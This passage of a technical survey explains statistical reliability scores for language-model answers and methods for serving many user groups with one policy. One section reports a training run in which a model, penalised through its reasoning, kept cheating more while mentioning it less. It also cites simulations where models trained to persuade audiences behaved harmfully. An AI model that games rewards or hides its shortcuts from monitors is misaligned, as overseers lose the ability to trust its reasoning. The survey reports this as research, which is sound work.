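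The rough confidence often comes from a model acting as judge. In a separate call, the developer asks it whether the answer is correct and tells it to reply only "True" or "False". The score is the probability the judge assigns to "True", divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Other methods measure how predictable the answer's wording was to the model, or how well several newly generated answers agree. Valentin and colleagues found that no single method was best on every dataset, and that combining several scores with logistic regression worked better than using any one alone.

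### Making groups out of text

Prompts come without a table of attributes, so somebody has to construct the groups. Detommaso and colleagues proposed two ways of doing it.

One way to form groups is to cluster *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Clustering software then finds groups of texts that lie close together. Fedorova and colleagues built their topic groups this way, and let a question belong to several groups. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, they got 39 groups. The clustering didn't use the subject labels, but one group contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones.

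The other way is to have a model answer yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics, needs high-school knowledge or is ambiguous. Each question defines a group. People can read such a list and add to it, which is much harder with clusters. But correcting a response requires knowing its groups, so every response in live use needs extra model calls. Also, a guarantee for ambiguous prompts applies to the prompts that the model labels ambiguous, and some of those labels may be wrong.

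The early results were mixed. Detommaso and colleagues tested four models, all small and now old, on six sets of questions. On MMLU, the raw scores had an average squared error of 0.305. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of correct answers at that score and ignores groups, reduced the error to 0.230. The original patching algorithm did worse, at 0.252, because it overfitted. With larger patches and early stopping it reached 0.225, and a logistic regression designed only for multiaccuracy reached 0.224. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary calibration, as Hansen and colleagues also found for other kinds of model.

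### Groups from the written reasoning

Groups built from prompts cannot separate a carefully reasoned response from a guess when the questions are similar. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Fedorova and colleagues also build groups from that text.

A larger model, Gemma4-31B, answers ten yes/no questions about each piece of reasoning without seeing the original question or the correct answer. Does the reasoning express uncertainty about the answer? Does it treat at least two answers as plausible and give a reason for each? Does it retract an earlier claim, or check a key step by a second method? The groups vary widely in size. Of 14,609 pieces of reasoning, 7,723 expressed uncertainty and only 402 contained a contradiction that the model left unresolved.

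Qwen3-8B answered each question once in two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and two sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA). It got 83% right on MMLU and only 21% on PopQA. It also acted as the True/False judge. The researchers fitted the corrections on one set of labelled answers and measured squared error, also called the *Brier error*, on another.

| Groups used to correct the score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
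|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All responses together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

On three of the four sets, the reasoning groups alone did nearly as well as both kinds together. Topics mattered more on PopQA.

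These gains depend partly on how poor the starting score was. A predictor that gave every MMLU answer the same score, 0.83, would have a Brier error of about 0.139. After ordinary calibration, the judge's score had an error of 0.137, so it contained almost no information about which answers were right. The results on MMLU-Pro were similar, with errors of 0.186 for the constant score and 0.184 for the judge. On these two exams, nearly all of the final predictor's information about correctness came from the groups. The judge was given only the question and the answer. A stronger judge, or one that was also given the reasoning, might leave much less for the groups to add. Fedorova and colleagues prefer groups because they can be added to any existing score, and because a new judge would have to be calibrated on topics again. Those are good practical reasons, but they don't settle which approach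 is more accurate.

The researchers also tried groups based on four features that need no second model: the length of the reasoning, and how often it contains hedges ("perhaps"), contrasts ("however") and tentative phrases ("I think"). When added to the topic groups, these groups achieved about three fifths of the full improvement on three of the sets and a fifth on PopQA.

In the computer-security case described earlier, a score that looked right on average hid a gap of about 40 percentage points in accuracy. That gap was measured on only 87 answers, 34 where the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers and 53 where it had not. A gap that wide is far more than chance would usually produce in samples of that size, but the researchers picked this case as an illustration from many combinations of topic, confidence and reasoning.

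Adding groups can make a predictor less accurate. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of case, A, B and C. Their true rates are 1, 0 and 0.6, and their scores start at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group is A and B together, the patching algorithm ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2. If a group containing every case is added, the largest available patch moves A and C to their joint average of 0.8, which is already B's score. All three kinds then have the same score, and the algorithm stops there because the example uses a loose tolerance. The average squared distance from the true rates is 0.24, compared with 0.053 without the extra group.

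### Topics the predictor was not fitted on

Corrections fitted to reasoning groups can also improve calibration for groups that nobody named. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections to the reasoning groups alone, calibration within topics improved on all four sets, although the algorithm had no information about topics. In all six MMLU topics that they examined closely, ordinary calibration overestimated the accuracy of answers with very high initial confidence if the reasoning expressed uncertainty and underestimated it if the reasoning did not, so the same correction helped in each topic.

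It did not always help enough. On PopQA, the squared calibration error in the worst topic fell from 0.436 to 0.192, but using topic groups reduced it to 0.090. Some of the smaller differences mean little because an average MMLU topic had only about 160 held-out questions, spread over ten confidence bands. With so few, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated predictor a squared error of around 0.01, roughly what the researchers measured for their best predictors.

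They also fitted predictors on one set of questions and tested them on another, for all twelve pairs. Adding reasoning groups to topics lowered the Brier error in every pair, and using reasoning groups alone lowered it further in eleven. This makes sense because a topic cluster fitted to exam questions may not match anything in a trivia set, while "expresses uncertainty" means the same in both.

Predictors that used reasoning groups transferred better, but often still poorly. A predictor fitted on MMLU with topic groups had a Brier error of 0.468 on PopQA, worse than the raw score's 0.382. Using reasoning groups reduced the error to 0.245, but a constant score equal to Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA would have achieved 0.166. The predictor was fitted on questions the model usually answered correctly, and nothing in the reasoning indicated that the model was usually wrong on PopQA. Reasoning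 features reduce the error for groups that are absent from the labelled data, but a developer still needs labels from the new population.

### Unsafe responses

The same researchers extended the method to safety with BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether a stored response was safe, and the groups came from that reasoning. Because the model judged the responses rather than writing them, the experiment tests whether a judge's reasoning reveals its mistakes. It provides no evidence on whether a model's own reasoning shows that it is about to write something harmful.

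The gain was small. Topic groups alone gave a Brier error of 0.107, and adding the ten original questions gave 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety, such as whether the judge described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102. The squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106, though the margins of error are wide enough that this rise could be chance. Even so, an error of 0.106 means that the score in that topic was typically off by roughly 33 percentage points (the square root of 0.106 is about 0.33), part of which is sampling noise. A developer could not safely use that score to decide what users in that topic see.

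### What a threshold guarantees

Suppose a developer shows a response only if its score $f(x)$ is at least $t$. Let $y$ be 1 for a safe response, let $g$ be a group in the class, and let $m$ be the share of all cases that belong to $g$ and pass the threshold. The failures shown to the group, as a share of all cases, are

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g\,\mathbf{1}\{f\ge t\}(1-y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,\mathbf{1}\{f\ge t\}(1-f)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[g\,\mathbf{1}\{f\ge t\}(f-y)\big].$$

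Every response that passes has a score of at least $t$, so the first term on the right is at most $(1-t)m$. The other term adds up the group's bias at all scores from $t$ upwards. It cannot exceed the multicalibration error $\varepsilon$, which counts the bias at every score in full. Dividing by $m$ gives

$$\text{failure rate among responses shown to } g \;\le\; 1-t+\frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

With a threshold of 0.95, an error of 0.001 and a shown mass of 0.01, the bound is 5% plus 10%, or 15%. It falls to 6% for a group ten times as large and rises to 105%, which is no guarantee, for a group a tenth of the size. An error of 0.001 is already ambitious. At the general rate for multicalibration, achieving it would take about a billion labelled cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

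The bound is mainly useful for groups that nobody has named. For a known group, labelling a few hundred of the responses its members saw gives a far better estimate.

Multiaccuracy would not be enough here, even with calibration over the whole population. The predictor in the earlier medical example met both conditions, yet 20% of the medical responses it scored at 0.9 were unsafe.

The bound also doesn't account for the responses the system withholds. If a share $a$ of a group's responses are correct, and the ones shown must be correct at a rate of at least $t$, then the system can show at most $a/t$ of the group's responses. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions correctly, so at a threshold of 0.95 a perfectly calibrated predictor could let through at most 22% of its answers. It would reach that limit only if its scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones almost perfectly.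 A predictor that gave every answer a score of 0.21 would be just as well calibrated, but it would block them all. The guarantee would then hold trivially, because the group would get no answers. Reports of a group's failure rate should therefore also give the share of responses the group was shown.

A gentler option is to show the response with its score and let the user decide. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, studied this with 703 people playing a card game. Players saw part of a pile of cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's probability for the colour and could change their guess. In one version, the visible cards misled players in a way that made a perfectly calibrated AI hard to use well.

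The researchers then multicalibrated the AI's probabilities on groups defined by the player's own confidence. Players ended up with the best available guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence was strong only for games in which the player's first guess was already the best one, so the clearest benefit was that fewer players gave up a good guess because of the AI. The gain was small and the task artificial, but the result suggests that it is worth defining some groups by what users believe before they see a score.

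### Choosing the failure rate first

In *conformal prediction*, the developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, and the method works out how much to output. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies this to sets of answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a separate verifier scores each one, giving better answers lower scores. The user gets every answer that scores below a cut-off. The set counts as a success if it contains at least one correct answer.

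The cut-off is calculated from prompts with known answers. Each prompt's value is the lowest score that any correct answer to it received, which is the cut-off that would have been just high enough for that prompt. With 99 such prompts and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 values, so the cut-off is high enough at least 90% of the time.

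This argument makes no assumption about how good the model or the verifier is. It needs only *exchangeability*, meaning that the 100 prompts could have come in any order with equal probability. That fails if the new prompts come from a different population, or if users craft their prompts to get past the check. Detommaso and colleagues state the same limit for their multicalibrated scores. (There is a practical limit as well, since no cut-off helps when none of the sampled answers is correct.)

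A single cut-off guarantees only the average success rate, and the rate on hard prompts can be well below it. Ye and colleagues build on a method by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès that makes the cut-off depend on features of the prompt. The method fits the cut-off using a regression that, for a 90% target, penalises a cut-off that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the fit towards the 90th percentile for each kind of prompt. The regression includes the new prompt, with trial values in place of its unknown score, so that the ranking argument still holds. If the features are group memberships, the success rate is at least 90% in every group, even when groups overlap.

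Unlike multicalibration's guarantee, this one does not weaken as a group shrinks, but the output becomes less useful. If a group overlaps with no other and has fewer than nine calibration prompts, the only cut-off that meets a 90% target is one that lets every answer through. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that does worse. The user also doesn't learn how likely any particular answer in the set is to be right.

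Ye and colleagues tested their method on TriviaQA, using answers from Llama-3-8B, an old, small model, and a target success rate of 70%. A single cut-off succeeded on 69.5% of prompts overall, but on only 49.3% in the worse of two groups. A version of their method that trims each set after its best accepted answer raised the worse group's rate to 62.8%, and a more cautious version that keeps the whole set raised it to 69.2%. However, an ordinary regression for the cut-off, without the step that provides the guarantee, reached 68.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the cut-off vary, and the step that provides the guarantee added very little to measured performance.

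On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trimmed version raised success in the worst of five difficulty bands from 79.9% to 88.5%, still well below the 95% target. The theorem covers only groups that the chosen features can express, so the shortfall doesn't contradict it. The researchers used a smooth curve in the estimated difficulty, and no such curve equals 1 inside a band and 0 outside it. A baseline that returned one answer per problem reached 86.5% in its worst band.

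The method withholds some content to meet its guarantee. In the TriviaQA test, the trimmed sets contained 0.88 answers on average. A non-empty set has at least one answer, so at least 12% of the prompts got none.

Other conformal methods delete doubtful claims from a long response until everything left is correct with a promised probability. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès extended their approach to this setting in 2024, and allowed a lower probability for prompts where a high one would delete too much. These methods count an empty response as a success because it contains no false claim. If a system meets a 90% target but blanks 80% of its responses, the failures can make up as much as 10% of all responses, and they all fall among the 20% that users see. Up to half of the visible responses could therefore contain an error. The threshold bound for multicalibrated scores limits the failure rate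 among shown responses only, which is the more relevant rate for a developer concerned with what users read.

### Why the score must stay out of training

A developer with a good safety score will be tempted to train the model to raise it. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this by fitting their predictor after the fact and never using its scores as a reward, so the scores don't train the model to change what it writes in its reasoning.

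Selecting answers by their scores can break calibration even without any training. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. Answers to easy prompts always score 0.9, and 95% of them are right. Answers to hard prompts score 0.9 half the time and lower otherwise, and 80% of those that score 0.9 are right. Overall, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are right, so the score is calibrated there. Now the developer draws ten answers to each prompt and shows one with the highest score. Nearly every hard prompt produces at least one answer that scores 0.9, so hard prompts make up about half of the shown answers at that score instead of a third, and accuracy there drops to about 87.5%.

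Training can do more harm, because it can also change what the features mean. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

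If 10% of solutions cheated at the start and cheating rose by the same 26%, the share that cheat among solutions whose reasoning never mentions a shortcut would go from 1.2% to 5.0%. A reliability predictor fitted before the run would still give those solutions a 98.8% chance of being honest, but they would cheat four times as often as that score implies.

This was one small run, not on a production model, and it penalised the reasoning directly. A reward based on a reliability score would act on the reasoning through the groups, and it is unknown how quickly that would weaken the signal. The incentive is the same, though, because a model that stops expressing doubt moves its responses into a group with higher scores. Fedorova and colleagues point out that their method requires only a statistical link between the text and the errors, not honest reasoning, and that new questions could detect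 new habits, such as a suspiciously confident tone. Detecting them would still require fresh labels and a newly fitted predictor after every round of training.

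## Training one policy to serve many groups of users

A developer can use a reliability score to block a bad response, but producing a better one requires training the *policy*, the model that chooses responses. Much of the training data comes from people picking the better of two responses to a prompt. People disagree about which response is better, so how well one policy can serve many groups depends on how the developer combines their choices.

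### From comparisons to a policy

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard method, has two stages. The first fits a *reward model*, which gives each response a number. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for choices between pairs. Suppose a person gets utility $u(a)$ from response $a$ and $u(b)$ from response $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that this person picks $a$ is then

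$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(a)-u(b))\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably people pick what they value more. At $\beta=4$, someone picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 98% of the time, but picks a response worth only 0.1 more than the other about 60% of the time. At $\beta=1$, they pick the one they value more only 73% of the time, even when the difference in value is as large as possible.

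In the second stage, the language model learns to write responses with high rewards while staying close to the model it started as, called the reference. The usual measure of how far it has moved from the reference is *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

A single reward model has to represent every user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person it describes a "mythical user". Suppose 80% of users get a utility of 1 from a short answer and 0 from a long one, while the other 20% get the reverse. The short answer gets the higher reward, so training pushes the policy towards always writing it. Average utility is then 0.8, the most any single answer could achieve, but a fifth of users get nothing.

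### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues start with a weaker requirement, that users do well on average. They analyse one prompt at a time with a fixed list of possible responses, so a policy is a *lottery* that gives each response a probability. Someone who knew every user's utilities could choose the lottery with the highest average utility. *Distortion* is that highest average divided by the average utility of the lottery that a method learns from comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the utility they could have had.

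Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons conceal how much people care. Take $\beta=4$, and suppose 17% of users get a utility of 1 from response $a$ and nothing from any other. The remaining 83% get nothing from $a$ and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks $a$, and the majority picks against it only 60% of the time, so $a$ wins half of its comparisons overall. Every other pair is a coin toss too, since nobody cares which of those responses they get. No amount of data can reveal that $a$ is special, yet it gives an average utility of 0.17, compared with 0.083 for any other response. With a long list of responses, a learner will most likely miss $a$, for a distortion of about 2.05. As the minority shrinks and the majority's preference weakens, the figure approaches

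$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

which is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.07 at $\beta=4$ and close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with one comparison per user can guarantee a lower distortion.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) matches this limit. It skips the reward model and looks for a lottery whose responses win at least half of their comparisons with responses drawn from any other permitted lottery.

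RLHF can do worse. Suppose 93% of users value response $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.25 and $b$ at 0, while the other 7% value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. With $\beta=4$, $b$ beats $c$ in 8.5% of their comparisons and $a$ beats $c$ in 7.9%, so if nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, the reward model will rank $b$ above $a$. This is harmless if the policy can write $c$. But if the reference policy almost never writes $c$, and training has to keep the new policy close to the reference, the choice is between $a$ and $b$. RLHF then picks $b$, for an average utility of 0.07 instead of 0.23, although users who compared the two directly would have picked $a$ 68% of the time.

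The loss from this kind of failure can grow exponentially with $\beta$, but RLHF usually does better than that result suggests. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference model writes. They show that without this mismatch, RLHF with a cap on rewards is within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. A developer who collects comparisons on the reference model's own outputs therefore has less reason to abandon RLHF, at least for the sake of the average user.

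### Overlapping groups

An average shows little about how well the assistant serves the 20% who wanted long answers. An assistant with user accounts often has some information about its users, from their settings or earlier conversations, and can use different lotteries for different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask whether one policy can match the optimal distortion for every listed group at once.

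If the groups do not overlap, the developer can run NLHF on each one. But a parent over 45 belongs to two groups and can get only one lottery. The developer could remove the overlap by splitting users into cells according to their combination of memberships, though $K$ groups can again produce up to $2^K$ cells.

Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), that instead keeps one "specialist" per group. Each specialist has a lottery and a weight. All specialists start with the reference lottery and equal weights, and each new user supplies a single comparison.

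1. Look up the user's groups and mix the lotteries of their specialists. Specialists with larger weights count for more. This mixture is the current policy for that user.
2. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random from the rest of the list, and ask the user to pick one.
3. Score the two responses. If the mixture gave the winner probability $w$ and the loser probability $l$, the winner scores $l/(w+l)$ and the loser scores $-w/(w+l)$. All other responses score 0.
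4. In every group the user belongs to, raise the specialist's weight if its lottery has a positive average score, and lower it if the average is negative.
5. Shift the same specialists' lotteries towards the winner and away from the loser. If a lottery has moved too far from the reference, pull it back to the permitted distance.
6. Save the policy as it stood before each comparison. The final policy is the average of all the saved ones.

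Suppose the mixture gave the winner a probability of 0.2 and the loser 0.6. The winner then scores 0.75 and the loser −0.25. The mixture's average score is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0, as it always is, so a comparison moves weight between specialists without adding to the total. If a specialist kept outscoring the policy on its own group, its weight would grow past any limit. Because the total doesn't grow, no specialist can outscore the policy for long. Each specialist also learns to score nearly as well as the best fixed lottery for its group, so no fixed lottery can beat the policy by much in any listed group, however the groups overlap.

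Brodkey and colleagues measure what remains by *exploitability*. For group $k$ and policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Expl}_k(\pi)=\max_{q}\ \big(\Pr\nolimits_k[q\text{ beats }\pi]-\Pr\nolimits_k[\pi\text{ beats }q]\big),$$

where $q$ ranges over the permitted lotteries and a random member of the group judges the responses. With $m$ responses, $T$ comparisons and a group mass of $p_k$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every group's exploitability is at most of order

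$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,\big(1+\tau+\log(K/\delta)+\log\log T\big)}{T\,p_k}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the permitted KL divergence from the reference. The factor $m-1$ depends on drawing one response from the current policy. If the pairs are random, the factor becomes $m(m-1)/2$, which is 15 instead of 5 for six responses.

The number of comparisons needed depends much more on a group's size than on how many groups there are. With six responses, 50 groups, a $\tau$ of 0.5, 95% confidence and the constants from the theorem, reaching an exploitability of 0.1 in a group of mass 0.01 takes about 470,000 comparisons from that group, or 47 million in all. Doubling the number of groups raises the total by about a tenth, while halving the group's mass doubles it. These comparisons all concern one prompt, so a developer would have to find a way to pool data across prompts, which the theorem does not cover.

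### From winning comparisons to utility

Exploitability counts wins, and a further step turns it into a bound on utility. Suppose the policy gives a user a response worth $u$, and a rival lottery would have given one worth $v$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy's chance of winning minus its chance of losing depends only on $u-v$. As this difference grows from 0 to 1, the margin rises with an initial slope of $\beta/2$, then flattens, and ends at $c=(e^\beta-1)/(e^\beta+1)$. The curve therefore lies below a line of slope $\beta/2$ and above a line of slope $c$, which gives

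$$\text{margin} \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,u - c\,v.$$

Let the rival be the group's best permitted lottery. Write $W^*$ for its average utility in the group and $W$ for the policy's. If exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$, the policy's average margin is at least $-\varepsilon$, and so

$$W \ge \frac{2c}{\beta}\,W^* - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $W^*/W$ falls to at most $\beta/(2c)$, the limiting factor that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. Because of the second term, an exploitability of 0.1 can reduce utility by up to 0.05 at $\beta=4$ and by up to 0.2 at $\beta=1$, where choices are noisier and so contain less information.

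Even a policy that knows every user's groups cannot achieve a better factor in the worst case. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the example with the hidden response $a$ can occur inside every group.

The guarantee is better for useful groups, which are not like that. Suppose that members of a group would get 0.80 on average if each received their own favourite response, and 0.75 from the best single lottery. At $\beta=4$, the general bound guarantees the group only 0.36, ignoring sampling error. Brodkey and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the loss relative to the best lottery is at most the 0.05 gap between those averages multiplied by the limiting factor minus one. This gives a guarantee of about 0.70. If everyone in the group shares a favourite response, and the policy is allowed to give it every time, distortion approaches 1.

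The list should also include the group of all users. Users who belong to several groups count towards the average of each one, so if the policy serves them well, two overlapping groups can each have a distortion of 2 while the whole population has a distortion of 3.

### Four coffees and six explanations of a blue sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, generated one comparison for each person in the training data and measured utility on held-out people. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with modest coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-off group.

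| Method | Coffees | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances for every response | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, choosing a coffee at random was better for the worst-off group than the policy either population-wide method learned. Both methods raised average utility by favouring coffees that the majority liked. When NLHF was allowed to move further from choosing at random, the population as a whole did better, but older people, women and less expert drinkers did worse. When GLHF was allowed to do the same, its worst-off group did better. Choosing at random did badly in the second study, partly because two of the six answers were false.

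GLHF clearly did better than NLHF, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers picked several of the groups because their preferences differed from the majority's, and they did not test other methods that use group membership. GLHF also beat a random coffee by only 0.04. The results do not confirm the theorem either. With about 3,000 comparisons, its bound on exploitability for people aged 45 and over is greater than 1, the largest value exploitability can take. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes the limiting factor infinite. With noisy choices at $\beta=4$, the coffee figures were similar (1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF). On short lists of options, the algorithm evidently does better than its guarantee. The second study shows the same, but it used a model to imitate people, so it is weaker evidence about people.

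### Groups that are not on the list

GLHF can handle overlapping groups but not unnamed ones, because it needs a list of groups before training starts. It also needs each user's group memberships, both in training and in use. In the coffee study, someone who had not reported their age or gender could not count towards those groups.

A policy can fail everyone in an unlisted group, even when that group is the overlap of two listed ones. Suppose the listed groups are parents and people over 45, everyone belongs to at least one, and half of each group belongs to the other. Users in only one group want a short answer, and users in both want a long one. The right length has a utility of 1 and the wrong length has a utility of 0. A policy that writes short answers for everyone gives each group an average utility of 0.5. Any fixed lottery would do the same, so the policy's distortion is 1 in both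 groups, and it is also 1 for the whole population. But everyone in the overlap gets a utility of 0, although the policy could have recognised them.

GLHF could not list every combination of attributes, as multicalibration does, because it stores and updates a specialist for every group, and 50 attributes have $3^{50}$ combinations. Data would be a smaller obstacle, since going from 50 groups to $3^{50}$ multiplies the number of comparisons by about eight. A developer would have to replace the list with a search. For each candidate response, the search would look for a group whose members prefer that response to what they now get. If each comparison is labelled as a win or a loss for the candidate, a weak agnostic learner can do this search.

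It is less clear what to do with such a group. Multicalibration patching has to end because each patch lowers the squared error, but a loop that keeps switching a group to a response it prefers may never end, because preferences can be cyclic. Suppose a third of the group ranks three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so there is always another response to switch to. The stable answer is a lottery that gives each response an equal chance, and GLHF's specialists approach such lotteries through gradual updates. A method for rich classes would need to combine this gradual learning with a search for such groups, and the resources it needed would depend on how hard the class is to learn.

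Rare groups still need a great many comparisons, and the guarantee does not cover groups absent from the population that supplied them.

### Other ways to serve people who disagree

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several weighted reward models without sorting annotators into groups. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that rank one response higher should match the share of people who prefer it. If 30% of annotators prefer the blunter of two answers, reward models with 30% of the total weight should rank it higher. Each reward model is then used to train its own policy, and the system can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random.

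Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard, but a set with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ models. Halpern and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3-8B, fitting each new model to the errors left by the earlier ones. On all four of their datasets, two to four models were enough to beat any single reward model that sides with the majority on every pair. Such a model is easy to beat because it is off by 37 percentage points whenever annotators split 63 to 37, the average split in one of the datasets.

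This approach preserves an unnamed minority's views alongside the majority's, which GLHF cannot do. But the calibration error is an average over prompts and pairs, so it can be large on the pairs that matter to a small group. The method also does not match people to policies. Without annotators' identities, the data cannot show whether the 30% who want bluntness on one prompt are the same people as the 30% who want caution on another.

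Worst-group training still uses named groups, but it trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by fitting a reward model to each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF serves the worst-off group badly when that group is also rare, because the group's reward model has too little data. In a test with film reviews, the minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its results came close to the majority's. SharedRep-RLHF learns the features of a good response from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. It improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20%. *TPO* (2026) broadens the worst case to include shifts inside each group, both in what its members ask and in which responses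 they prefer.

Worst-group training still works when users' groups are unknown at the time of use, because a shared policy does not need to know who is asking. However, it optimises only the lowest group score. If one group can get at most 0.4 from any policy and another could get 0.9, a policy that gives both 0.4 counts as optimal. Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's result with that group's own best lottery, which shows the second group's loss.

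Competition might also serve users whom no single developer has served well. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults models from several drug companies. Each model promotes good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If all the companies take part, these biases cancel when the models' goals are averaged, leaving the doctor's own goal. They prove that if some weighted average of the providers' goals is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's, then in any equilibrium the user loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with using a perfectly aligned model. In an equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to perfect advice, so the switch would not improve the outcome by the weighted average of their goals either. Because that average is close to the user's goal, the user must already be doing almost as well as they would with perfect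 advice. The theorem assumes that users make the best possible use of the models, and that perfect advice leads to the same decision whoever gives it. A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends a similar guarantee to each of many users if providers can tailor their models to the individual. If every provider must offer everyone the same model, there are equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing useful. Nobody has to list any groups, but the condition on the providers' goals has to hold for each user, and a developer is least likely to have checked it for unusual users.

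### Is a preferred response an aligned one?

A group may prefer flattery, a comforting falsehood or help with harming someone else. A policy trained to give every group its favourite response would then behave worse the better its training worked. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) offers some evidence that this happens in practice. In its simulations of sales, elections and social media, training models to win over an audience made them more successful but also produced harmful behaviour as a by-product. GLHF has no built-in defence against this. In the blue-sky study, the two false answers were rarely anyone's favourite. If a group had preferred one of them, the algorithm would have given the group that answer, and the group's distortion would have looked excellent.

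A developer can answer this objection by separating what is permitted from what people prefer. GLHF chooses only among the responses on its list, so the developer can remove false or dangerous ones before training and leave the groups to differ over length, tone and technical detail. The bound on exploitability also holds for any kind of judgement, not only users' tastes, so clinicians could compare the medical answers on patients' behalf. Halpern and colleagues similarly suggest that, on highly contested or sensitive subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a faithful reflection of what people think.

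Some responses affect people other than the user, and the user's utility leaves those people out. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study decisions that affect other people, such as who should receive a donated kidney. They show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The limits protect only the people whose utilities the developer has included.

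Separating the two questions is sensible, but the whole scheme then depends on the check that decides which responses are permitted. That check may itself be a predictor that misses some kinds of bad response. If it passes false medical answers in Spanish, and the users who receive them prefer them to true ones, groupwise training will teach the policy to give the false answers.

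## New objectives and new populations

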